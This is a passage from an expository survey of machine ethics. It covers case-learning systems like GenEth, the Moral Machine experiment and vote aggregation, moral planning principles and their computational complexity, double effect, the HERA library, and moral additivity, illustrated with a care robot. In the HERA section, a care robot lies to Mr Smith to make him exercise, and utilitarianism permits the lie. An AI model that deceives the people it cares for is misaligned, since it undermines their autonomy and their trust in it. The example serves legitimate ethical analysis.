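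### When the cases run out

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general version that doesn't start from a fixed list of duties. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, and the program adds duties and widens their scales as needed. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist must name a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. This can reveal a consideration that everyone had overlooked, but an ethicist who has been inconsistent can always invent a feature to hide the inconsistency.

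The Andersons tested the learned principles by asking five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed on every question. The test was easy because 60% of the questions were cases the system had learned from, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Most of the disagreement was about treatment refusals, although the Andersons had started with medical ethics partly because they expected more consensus there.

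Even if the experts agree on every training case, those cases may fit more than one principle. Suppose a program gives one point for moderate harm and two for severe harm, scores lost benefit the same way, and challenges a doubtful refusal when the total reaches two. This rule also fits all four of MedEthEx's training cases. There are only 18 versions, few enough for ethicists to check them all, and the rule differs from the learned principle in only one, where accepting a doubtful refusal would allow moderate harm but lose no benefit.

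GenEth learned its driving principle from six cases about when a car should take control from its driver. One clause of the principle makes an action preferable if it does more to keep the car in its lane, whatever else happens. Another makes an action preferable if it does more to prevent harm to people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the automatic control can only hold the car in its lane. Taking control is preferable under the first clause and leaving the driver in control is preferable under the second, so GenEth treats the two actions as equally good.

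Anderson and Anderson say that the principle doesn't cover everything a driving system should do and that more cases would refine it. Adding one case with a child in the road would correct this fault. But the six cases didn't reveal it, because the principle fits all of them.

### If the experts disagree

Anderson and Anderson respond to the worry that ethicists won't agree by pointing out that they already agree about a great deal, such as the wrongness of slavery, and that a program can change as ethicists settle more questions. They also think numbers help to locate a disagreement. Two ethicists who differ about a refusal can find out whether they disagree about how much harm it will do or about how much weight harm should have.

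Their last reply is that machines should probably not act where ethicists have reached no consensus. A reminder robot can follow this advice by fetching a nurse. The care robot that sees Ben about to step on broken glass can't, because it has no time to ask. If ethicists disagreed about whether to risk knocking him over, its designers would still have to decide what it should do or keep it out of the corridor.

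### Forty million decisions

The Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016, is the largest attempt to find out what the public thinks. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) report 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma shows a self-driving car that can't avoid killing one of two groups, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20 that includes a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

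The experimenters varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or large
- higher or lower social status
- crossing legally or illegally
- passengers or pedestrians
- staying on course or swerving

Because the website varied several factors at once, the experimenters could estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would spare a group. The three strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so people chose the young about three times out of four. People also showed weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of higher status.

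Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America and France. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a strong preference for sparing women. People in countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in more unequal countries more strongly favoured those of higher status.

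A carmaker that wanted to follow public opinion would first have to decide which country's opinion to follow. Using one set of weights everywhere would override some countries' preferences, while using local weights would make an old man's protection depend on which country he was in.

### From individual choices to a group verdict

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned the Moral Machine's data into a program that could choose for a car. They used 18.3 million choices by 1.3 million people, and their method has four steps:

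1. Collect choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Learn a set of weights for each voter.
3. Average the weights of all the voters.
4. When a dilemma comes up, score each outcome with the average weights and choose the highest.

In the second step, 23 features describe each outcome, such as how many doctors or dogs are in a group and whether its members are crossing legally. A voter's score for an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. The model allows for some randomness, so the chance that a voter prefers outcome x to outcome z is

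P = Φ(score of x − score of z)

where Φ is a standard curve that turns a difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 point gives 84%. The program chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most likely.

Averaging makes the last step fast enough for a car, which couldn't evaluate 1.3 million separate models in an emergency. It also means the designers don't have to choose between voting systems. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that when a single model of this kind describes a population, the outcome with the highest score is an acceptable winner under all the common voting rules.

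But the single model replaces disagreement between voters with random variation around one average voter, and the average can go against the majority. Suppose two voters prefer outcome A by 1 point each and a third prefers outcome B by 2.5. The average favours B, although two of the three would usually vote for A. Because stronger preferences count for more, the method is in this respect closer to Gips's weighted sum than to an election.

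In practice, averaging and voting rarely choose different outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the two in 3,000 dilemmas, using a simulated vote in which each sampled voter ranked the outcomes and gave more points to higher-ranked ones. Both methods chose the same outcome in 98.2% of dilemmas with two outcomes and 95.1% of those with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the weights were right to begin with.

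The weights for individual voters are doubtful, because each person answered only about 14 questions and the model has 23 weights. Many sets of weights fit a voter's answers, just as several principles fit MedEthEx's four cases. In simulations with 20 features, the predicted winner was right 74.6% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 88.2% of the time with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out over a million voters. They also cite later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters resemble one another.

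The approach used in a smaller project may suit a care robot better. A charity in Pittsburgh wanted a program to decide which organisations should receive donated food, and a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees acted as the voters. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. A care home could ask its residents, relatives and staff in the same way, since they know what a fall or a late painkiller means and will be affected by the robot's decisions.

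### Whether a majority should decide

Moral Machine users were somewhat more willing to save an executive than a homeless person. A program that learned from them would reproduce this preference, and its popularity does not seem to make it acceptable. Noothigattu and colleagues cite the hope that individuals' moral mistakes will cancel out when a program combines many views. That works for mistakes that point in different directions, but combining views does not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

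*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) makes a related objection, pointing out that Noothigattu and colleagues describe their system's decisions as credible, which is not the same as ethical. It adds that choosing the features is itself an ethical decision. The Moral Machine recorded status but not race, and voters did not make the moral decision to leave race out. The Andersons' method involves a similar choice, because somebody decided that three duties were enough to describe a refusal.

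Under majority rule, a minority can also lose every time. If 70% of voters would protect passengers first and 30% would protect pedestrians, the program would always put passengers first. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier concerns about fairness when a program combines the moral views of a diverse population. The title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) refers to the same concern.

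*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) seeks consent instead of taking an average. It treats each country in the Moral Machine data as a voter with 24 learned weights. A country approves a policy if the two agree on more than half of the dilemmas about which the country has a strong opinion. This guards against a compromise that suits nobody, but the threshold is low, because a country could approve a policy that it disagrees with on nearly half of those dilemmas.

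Awad and colleagues make a more modest case for public surveys. They say that policymakers need not do what the public prefers, but should know when a rule will be unpopular, because people may refuse to buy or tolerate cars that follow it. They give the example of a rule that a German ethics commission proposed in 2017, which would prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. They expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children under it. Their argument seems right, and it uses the survey as evidence of what people will accept without treating it as a moral authority.

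Noothigattu and colleagues also limit the vote's role. Their program would consult it only if no technical solution or legal rule settled the matter, and they want to add ethical principles over time. Experts could then supply the vetoes, and the public could settle whatever remained. The German rule would remove age, gender, fitness and social status from the Moral Machine's nine factors, leaving five for the public to weigh. I expect that removing those four would eliminate most of the objectionable results, along with one of the public's three strongest preferences.

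### Rare dilemmas and certain deaths

In the Moral Machine, each character's death or survival is certain, and the car always identifies doctors and criminals correctly. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. They respond to the complaint that such dilemmas are rare by saying that people should still agree on the answers beforehand.

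That is a fair reply about crashes, but most of a car's moral decisions are about small risks, such as those the trajectory planner spreads among road users. A designer could multiply the public's weights by the probability of each death. But nobody asked the voters whether a 1% risk of killing a child should count one hundredth as much as a child's death, or whether the preference for the young should apply at all when a car decides how much room to leave a cyclist.

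A percentage of votes also doesn't measure how much people value something. Noothigattu and colleagues note, about a study of kidney patients, that if 90% of choices favour a young patient over an old one, it doesn't follow that the young patient's life is worth nine times as much. Nearly everyone would choose a slightly better outcome over a slightly worse one, so a small difference in value can produce a large majority.

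Researchers nevertheless use the Moral Machine's results as a standard for other systems. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) puts 10,000 dilemmas to language models and measures how far their preferences on the nine factors are from the human average. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) makes a similar comparison for models trained to follow particular moral preferences. By such a measure, a model that ignored social status would do worse than an otherwise identical model that shared the public's bias. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that, according to Awad, the experiment was originally meant only to describe people's preferences.

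### Whether people give the same answer twice

All these methods rely on people's answers staying much the same from one week to the next. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Thirty people took part in the first study and 82 in the second, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that appeared every time, with the patients and their details in a different order.

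In one pair from the second study, patient A would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 and had waited seven. The patients also differed in weight, elderly dependents and how much they could work afterwards. About 63% of answers favoured A. On average, each person gave their own more frequent answer 86% of the time.

Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time on controversial pairs. On the second study's uncontroversial pairs, they did so at most 1% of the time. The second study asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in under 2% of cases, so few of the changes were slips. People changed their answers more often when they found a decision difficult. Boerstler and colleagues also report that in an earlier study of sacrificial dilemmas, which are closer to the Moral Machine's, 8–20% of participants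 switched sides between sessions.

This matters less for a national average than for a robot that learns from one person. If individual changes are random, about as many people will switch in each direction, and the average will hardly change. Boerstler and colleagues studied individuals, and when they fitted a model to each session separately, the models made significantly different predictions. A care robot that learned Ann's preferences on Monday might therefore treat her differently from one that learned them on Thursday.

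People may also change their answers because they have reconsidered. The robot should average Ann's answers if they vary at random but drop the old ones if she has changed her mind, and a list of her choices alone may not show which has happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) addresses this problem for AI systems that learn from human feedback, and *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) asks whether the usual learning methods suit moral preferences at all.

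Asking Ann each question several times would at least show which of her answers change. The robot can act on the answers that stay the same. If her answers to a question vary, it could ask her again when the situation arises, if the decision can wait.

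## Judging a whole plan instead of one action at a time

Once the robot knows what Ann wants, it usually needs several steps to do it, and judging each step separately doesn't settle whether the whole plan is acceptable. Suppose the robot mops the corridor in the evening and then switches off the light so that the residents can sleep. Neither step is harmful alone, but together they leave Ben crossing a wet floor in the dark to reach the bathroom. A good plan can also need a harmful step. If only the night nurse has the key to the medicine cupboard, the robot has to wake her to get Ann's painkiller. A program that rejected every step that made someone worse off would leave Ann in pain.

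*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) compares judging a plan to choosing ingredients at a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple might each score above 9 out of 10 and still taste disgusting together. So a program judging a plan has to evaluate what the steps do in combination.

### Describing a plan to a program

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019), Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel work out what six moral principles require of a whole plan. Their program describes the world as a state, which is a list of facts such as "the lever points right". An action changes some of these facts and may be possible only when certain facts hold. Events such as a tram moving forward happen by themselves at set times. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to one in which the goal is met.

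The designers also supply a utility function, which gives every action and every fact a number that is negative if it is bad, zero if neutral and positive if good. An action's number doesn't have to match its effects, so designers can mark lying as bad even when a lie does no damage. The utility of a state is the sum of the numbers of its facts.

In this version of the switch case, the tram reaches the junction at time 1 and the people at time 2, so the bystander has to pull the lever at time 0. The five people count +5 alive and −5 dead, and the one person +1 alive and −1 dead. Pulling the lever is neutral. The footbridge case has the same numbers for life and death, but pushing counts −1. In both cases the goal is that the five survive. Acting leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing to one worth −5 + 1 = −4.

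### Six tests

The six principles judge a plan as follows:

- Deontology permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative number.
- Utilitarianism permits a plan if no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state.
- Do-no-harm permits a plan if every bad fact in the final state would still be there whichever steps the agent left out.
- The Asimovian principle permits a plan if no alternative plan would avoid any of the bad facts in its final state.
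- Do-no-instrumental-harm permits a plan if no bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal.
- Double effect permits a plan if it passes the tests for deontology and do-no-instrumental-harm, the goal contains something good and nothing bad, and the final state has a utility above zero.

Here are the verdicts on each option, where "yes" means permissible. Some verdicts on doing nothing are not in the paper but follow from its definitions.

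| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing (either case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Yes | No | Yes |
| Utilitarianism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do-no-harm | No | No | Yes |
| Asimovian | No | No | No |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Double effect | Yes | No | No |

The deontological rule distinguishes the two cases only because the designers assigned −1 to pushing and 0 to pulling. Beyond applying that judgment, the program only searches the plan for negative numbers.

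The Asimovian principle forbids every option in both cases because it applies to each harm separately, regardless of the harm that avoiding it would cause. The bystander could avoid killing one person by not pulling the lever, but five others would then die whom pulling it would have saved.

Utilitarianism always permits at least one option but demands a great deal. If the robot could bring Ann her painkiller and also close a draughty window, a plan that only brings the painkiller is impermissible.

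The principle of double effect rules out doing nothing because the final state is worth −4. In the footbridge case, it therefore rules out both options. This seems wrong, because people usually invoke the principle to explain why the bystander should leave the man alone. A designer could avoid this problem by applying the test only to plans that reach their goal.

### Leaving out steps

The do-no-harm test counts a harm as caused by the agent if leaving out some of the plan's steps would have avoided it. To check this, the program replaces those steps with empty actions, skips any later steps that have become impossible, and sees whether the harm is still there at the end.

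To check whether a plan causes harm, the program must try leaving out groups of steps as well as single steps. Suppose the robot parks a laundry cart in front of a fire exit and then parks a food trolley beside it, and either one alone would block the exit. If the program leaves out only one of these steps, the exit is still blocked, so neither step appears to cause the harm. The program finds the harm only when it leaves out both.

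Comparing the whole plan with doing nothing can also miss harm. Suppose there is broken glass in the corridor when the robot starts. The robot sweeps it into a bin and later tips the bin over in the same place. The glass would still be there if the robot had done nothing, so by this comparison the robot did no harm. The program has to keep the sweeping and leave out the tipping to find that Ben could have had a clear floor. Any combination of steps might be the one that matters, so the program may have to try them all.

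The do-no-harm test's definition of avoidable harm gives an odd result in *Moral Planning* (Benninger 2018), a student project at the University of Freiburg that built a planner around the test. In one puzzle, a player must push either of two crates onto a target square. One crate is on a railway track, and a train is coming. The shortest plan has three steps (right, right, push up) and moves the other crate, so the train crashes, just as it would if the player did nothing. But if the player skips the first step, the remaining two happen to push the crate off the track. Under the definition, the crash was therefore avoidable, so the plan is impermissible.

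Benninger accepts this verdict, and moving the crate is certainly better. But the player didn't cause the crash, and a principle against doing harm wasn't supposed to apply to such cases. The verdict also depends on how the programmer writes the actions. If each move specifies its squares, as in "go from square 2 to square 3", skipping the first step makes the later ones impossible. The crash then seems unavoidable, and the same plan passes.

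The do-no-harm test checks only the final state, so it also lets a robot hurt someone as long as it repairs the damage before the plan ends. Lindner and colleagues suggest that designers who object to this can add a fact, such as "Ben has been in pain", that becomes true when the harm occurs and stays true from then on.

### Harm as a means

To test whether a harm is a means, the program keeps all the steps but deletes the harmful effect from some of them. If the plan then fails to reach its goal, the harm was a means. In the switch case, the five survive whether or not the tram kills the man on the side track, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, deleting the effect of the push leaves the man on the bridge, and the five die.

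Again the program has to try combinations of deletions. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a plan that lights a room with both a lamp and a candle so that someone can see an object. If the program deletes the light from only one of them, the person can still see the object, although light is obviously a means to seeing. Always deleting every occurrence would fail in other cases. If a plan presses a toggle switch twice, deleting both presses leaves the lamp in the same final state, while deleting one changes it.

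The footbridge result depends on the model treating "dead on the track" as a single fact, so that deleting the man's death also removes his body from the tram's path. If a designer used separate facts for where he is and whether he is alive, the program could delete his death and leave him on the track, where he would still stop the tram. His death would then no longer be a means, and do-no-instrumental-harm would permit the push. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because it seems like a cheat to say that the pusher needs only the man's body on the track and not his death. Double effect would still forbid the push, but only because the designers gave pushing a value of −1.

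The last condition of double effect, which is supposed to ensure that the good outweighs the bad, has a similar weakness. It adds up the value of every fact in the final state, including good ones unrelated to the plan. Suppose pulling a lever would save one person and kill three, and the model also includes ten people standing safely on a platform, each worth +1. The final state is worth 1 − 3 + 10 = 8, so the plan passes all the conditions. A safer version would compare the final state with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

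### Earlier programs for double effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, had already turned the principle into conditions for a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical statements. An action passes if it isn't forbidden, its net benefit exceeds a set threshold, the agent intends a good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. They also wanted the agent to wish it didn't have to act, but left this condition for later because it is hard to automate.

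Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means removes the people and things involved in the harm instead of the harm itself. If the man on the footbridge didn't exist, nothing would stop the trolley, so harming him is a means. The result is the same even if his death is treated as separate from his position, which is an advantage over the later test. But the test can also count accidental harm as a means. Suppose a nurse opens a locked door for the robot, and the robot bruises her arm on its way through to Ann. Without the nurse, the robot would never have reached Ann, so the bruise counts as a means to delivering the painkiller. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is far from perfect.

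They tried it on two trolley cases with two people on the main track. Diverting the trolley passed every condition, and pushing the man failed only the condition about means. In the diversion case, the program took 0.6 seconds to simulate doing nothing and 1.1 seconds to simulate diverting the trolley. Checking whether the death was a means took another 0.5 seconds. A robot that needed all three results would take more than two seconds to judge one action, and by then Ben would have reached the glass.

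Govindarajulu and Bringsjord stress that judging a machine's action requires knowing what the machine intends. They imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The two cars have the same utilities and options and do the same thing, but only the car without that intention satisfies double effect. Nobody can verify that a system follows the principle without inspecting its intentions, and asking the system works only if it answers truthfully. A planner avoids this problem because somebody gives it an explicit goal.

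They also sketched a definition of "means" for planners. A fact is a means to a result if one step in the plan requires the fact and a later step produces the result. Lindner and colleagues object that this overlooks how different steps can serve different parts of a goal. Suppose the robot spills water, mops it up and then brings Ann her painkiller. Mopping requires a wet floor and comes before the delivery, so the definition would count the spill as a means of relieving Ann's pain.

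### HERA and IMMANUEL

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that judges single actions by several principles. These include utilitarianism, double effect and a Pareto principle, which forbids an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. The designers supply the utilities, the agent's intentions and a causal model, in which each consequence is true or false depending on the action and on other consequences.

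In one example, a care robot falsely tells Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard if he doesn't exercise. The lie gets him moving and makes him healthier. His false belief counts −1 and his health +5. Utilitarianism permits the lie. Double effect forbids it because the false belief is what makes him exercise. The Pareto principle permits both lying and not lying, since each option is worse than the other in one respect.

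In another example, a boat will sink unless the crew throws the heaviest person overboard, which would save the other three. All three principles permit this. Double effect permits it because the heaviest person would drown anyway, so the throw doesn't count as a cause of the death. This follows from a model in which people are either dead or alive at the end, which leaves out any objection to killing someone who still had an hour to live. The later Asimovian test would also permit the throw, because no option saves the heaviest person, and would forbid doing nothing. That test therefore does permit some plans, as long as every remaining harm is unavoidable.

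HERA includes several principles partly so that a robot can tell when they disagree, and then hesitate or ask a person. A prototype robot, IMMANUEL, runs the HERA library and explains its verdicts aloud, for instance that a lie would use a bad means. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans*, a 2020 paper from King's College London, extends this kind of explanation to whole plans. But people may blame a robot more if it admits doubt. In a study that Lindner summarises in *Felix Lindner Publications*, 80 people watched a robot explain a moral dilemma and its decision. Those who didn't already know the dilemma blamed the robot more for the same action when it sounded uncertain.

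A HERA robot can also be unsure what people value. In a deliberately silly example, it can either bake a cake or kill three people, and it starts out with no idea whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise something good as something bad, and four times as likely to condemn something bad as something good. After the robot has seen someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, it is 80% sure that utilitarianism permits baking and 20% sure that it permits killing. Under the Pareto principle, the figures are 96% and 36%. The figure for killing is higher because the Pareto principle permits it even if both options are bad, since they are bad in different ways. Evidence about values can therefore change the robot's verdict, but two observations still leave it far too unsure that killing is impermissible.

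### What the checks cost

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is in co-NP if a program can quickly confirm a "no" when given the right evidence. Do-no-harm is in co-NP because, if someone points out which steps to omit, the program can quickly confirm that the harm disappears. To approve the plan, however, it has to rule out every possible omission. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A "complete" problem is at least as hard as any other in its class.

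Lindner and colleagues prove how hard each of their checks is:

| Principle | Difficulty of checking a plan | What the program has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Time proportional to the plan's length | Each action once |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | Ways of leaving out steps |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | Ways of deleting bad effects |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete | Ways of deleting bad effects |
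| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete | States that other plans could reach |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | Other plans that avoid a remaining harm |

For do-no-harm, the proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a plan. The puzzle is to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each value is true if a certain step stays in the plan and false if it is left out. The plan's harm is avoidable only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast check for harm would solve every such puzzle quickly.

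Utilitarianism and the Asimovian principle are harder to apply because the program has to search through plans other than the one it is judging. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) finds the same difficulty in a different formal system, where deciding whether any plan can satisfy all of an agent's values at once is PSPACE-complete.

Nobody has proved that fast methods for these checks are impossible. A proof that P and NP are different would rule them out, but the question has been open since 1971 (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI proofs of a related conjecture in algebra, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a "warmup" for P versus NP.

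The classes also describe the worst case, and real plans may be easier to judge. Benninger tested this with puzzles in which a player pushes crates around a board that contains a cat and a railway track. In one puzzle, an ordinary planner took a few milliseconds to find a five-step plan that killed the cat. The shortest plan the moral planners found had 22 steps. One of them, which searched normally and checked only finished plans, found it in less than a second.

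When Benninger added a train crash that nobody could prevent, the same version took more than 800 seconds. Three other versions, which also checked unfinished plans, hadn't finished after an hour. The final state had previously contained no harm to investigate, but now the program had to confirm that none of the 4,194,304 ways of keeping or leaving out the 22 steps would have prevented the crash.

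A care home is more like the puzzle with the crash, since it always contains some harm that the robot didn't cause. If the model includes Ann's arthritis as a bad fact, the program has to check each plan to see whether any part of it causes the arthritis. Engineers could avoid much of this work by leaving out harms that none of the robot's actions can affect.

Even so, a robot that has to act within seconds can check only short plans. The 2014 consequence engine ran 30 simulations in half a second. At that speed, simulating a plan with every possible combination of steps left out would take about half a second for five steps, 17 seconds for ten, and 19 hours for 22. The robot could check its route to Ann before it sets off, then use a quick veto and single-action predictions when Ben appears. But once it stops for Ben, it has left the plan it checked, so it needs to check the remaining steps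 again before it moves on.

Finding the best plan is even harder. If any combination of four possible actions can form a plan, Stenseke counts 15 plans, or 64 if the order matters. With ten actions, the same formulas give 1,023 and 9,864,100. Stenseke concludes from this and other results that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because Ann's robot needs to find only an acceptable way to bring her painkiller, not the best one.

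### Choosing the plan with the least regret

In their tests, Lindner and colleagues assume that the outcome of each step is known in advance. Kolker and colleagues drop this assumption and allow for several moral theories at once. Their planner chooses a policy, which specifies an action for every situation that might arise at each point in time. A policy can lead to many histories, each with its own probability.

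To compare policies, they use a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson called hypothetical retrospection. The program imagines looking back on the decision from the end of each history. A moral theory objects to what happened if two things are true:

1. Another policy could have led to a better history by that theory's standards.
2. The theory would already have expected that other policy to do better when the agent made the choice.

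The second condition prevents bad luck from counting as a bad decision. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, it will regret missing the chance to save lives. But if it researches the drug and fails, it has nothing to regret, because the research was the better choice at the time.

For each policy, the program adds up the probabilities of the histories that are objectionable under each theory, and it picks the policy with the lowest total. If designers rank one theory above another, objections based on the lower theory don't count against a policy that is preferable under the higher one.

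The main example concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, a new supply arrives in two hours. If Hal waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour. The table applies the procedure to two policies, waiting both hours and stealing at once, and to two theories of equal rank. One theory is utilitarian and counts each death as −10, and the other forbids all stealing.

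| Policy and history | Probability | Utility | Utilitarian objects | No-stealing rule objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, Hal lives | 16% | 0 | No | No |
| Wait, Hal dies | 84% | −10 | Yes | No |
| Steal, both live | 60% | 0 | No | Yes |
| Steal, one dies | 30% | −10 | No | Yes |
| Steal, both die | 10% | −20 | No | Yes |

Stealing has a higher expected utility (−5) than waiting (−8.4), so there is no utilitarian objection to it, even when both people die. But every history in which Hal steals is open to objection under the no-stealing rule. The objections total 0.84 for waiting and 1 for stealing, so Hal should wait.

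This example shows a weakness in the method, which measures how likely regret is but not how serious it would be. If an action is certain to break an absolute rule, that rule adds 1 to the total, and no single opposing theory can add more, however many lives are at stake. Even if stealing the insulin would save a thousand people, the utilitarian theory could at best produce a tie. Designers can prevent this by ranking the theories, but then the lower-ranked theory loses whenever the two conflict.

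With only one theory, the procedure picks the policy with the best expected result, because that theory provides no grounds for objecting to it. So retrospection can change the choice of policy only when there are several theories.

### Testing the planner on stolen insulin

Kolker and colleagues made the story longer for their tests. The new supply arrives after 200 minutes, and Hal decides what to do every ten minutes. In each ten-minute period without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying and Carla has a 10% chance. Hal may get caught on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money for what he takes. One theory considers only Hal's welfare, another only Carla's, and some tests add a rule about stealing.

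| Theories and their ranking | What Hal does | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare equal | Steals | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | Waits at home | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steals | 0 |
| Both equal, plus an equal rule against stealing | Steals | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare and a rule allowing paid-for stealing first, Carla's welfare second | Steals and leaves the larger sum | 0.147 |

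The rule against stealing doesn't stop Hal here. A likely reason is that he often dies or gets caught before he finds the insulin, so the policy breaks the rule in only some of its histories. If so, the rule has less influence because Hal is likely to fail, which is a strange reason to permit an attempted theft.

Kolker and colleagues suggest that the 0.109 in the first row probably comes from histories in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. By their own definitions, it should come from histories in which Carla is harmed. Hal's expected welfare is the same in the first row as when his welfare has priority, so no other policy is better under his theory, and only Carla's theory can provide grounds for an objection. They also say that compensation reduces regret from 0.237 to 0.147, but the last row also lowers Carla's rank, which alone could explain the drop.

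The planner can also handle ordinary goals and costs. This creates a new danger, because a system that manages a company's investments might keep giving to charity until the company is bankrupt. Kolker and colleagues therefore limit what the agent may spend before it reaches its goal. When they gave Hal a budget, the planner chose the policy within it that was best for Carla.

Each test took between 52 and 77 milliseconds on a laptop, which would be fast enough for a robot in a corridor. But the problem had only 286 combinations of situation and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially, and the program has to compare the histories of different policies. Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that deserve more ethical scrutiny. In a care home, that might mean deciding in advance what the robot should do if a resident refuses a dose, and storing that policy.

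## Whether a moral consideration has the same weight in every situation

A stored policy works only if the considerations behind it count for as much during the robot's shift as they did when the designers chose the scores. Ann's request for her painkiller is normally a reason to bring it. But if she took a full dose an hour ago and has forgotten, her request looks like a reason to fetch the nurse, since it suggests that she is confused.

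A program with fixed weights can get this right. If a request counts +3 and the risk of an overdose −50 (invented numbers), the robot withholds the painkiller. But if Ann keeps asking and each request adds 3 points, the seventeenth gets her a second dose. If her request now counts against giving her the dose, each repetition strengthens the case for calling the nurse.

When people rate two misdeeds together, the rating is not simply the sum of the ratings they give each one separately, but that might be due to how people rate misdeeds. Some philosophers argue that moral considerations themselves don't combine by simple addition.

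### The additive fallacy

The philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by until he dies. The stories differ only in that one man kills his cousin and the other lets him die, yet neither man seems to behave worse. Rachels inferred that this difference doesn't matter in euthanasia either.

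Brown (2020) uses this example in *The Significance of Value Additivity* to explain an objection by Shelly Kagan. In *The additive fallacy*, Kagan (1988) argued that such comparisons rely on the unstated assumption that each factor contributes separately to a sum. If killing adds k points to the badness of an act, the two stories differ in badness by k. Since they seem equally bad, k must be 0, and if the factors simply add up, it is 0 in every other case too.

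The inference fails if moral considerations combine in a different way. Suppose malice scores 50 for badness, killing scores 20, letting die scores 0, and an act is as bad as its worst feature. Both cousins act with malice, so both stories score 50. Without malice, killing scores 20 and letting die scores 0, so whether someone kills or lets die now changes the score by 20, though it made no difference in the cousins' stories.

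A designer can commit the same fallacy by measuring a factor's weight in one scenario and using it everywhere. People who see no moral difference between a robot spilling water and failing to stop a spill may still see one between it knocking Ben over and failing to catch him. The weights that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to the Moral Machine votes depend on a similar assumption, because crossing illegally changes the score by the same amount whoever is crossing.

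Brown also discusses a view of Kant's on which happiness is good for virtuous people to have and bad for vicious people to have. These numbers represent it:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 points in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, so it has no single weight. A program that gives happiness a fixed weight can't represent Kant's view, though many people would reject that view.

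### Holism about reasons

Jonathan Dancy goes further than Kagan and defends holism about reasons, the view that a consideration can have different weight in different situations, or even count for an action in one and against it in another. For example, someone who has borrowed a book from a friend normally has a reason to return it to that friend. Dancy thinks that if the friend stole the book from a library, this reason disappears rather than being outweighed by the library's claim.

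Another of his examples is about evidence. When something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the thing is blue.

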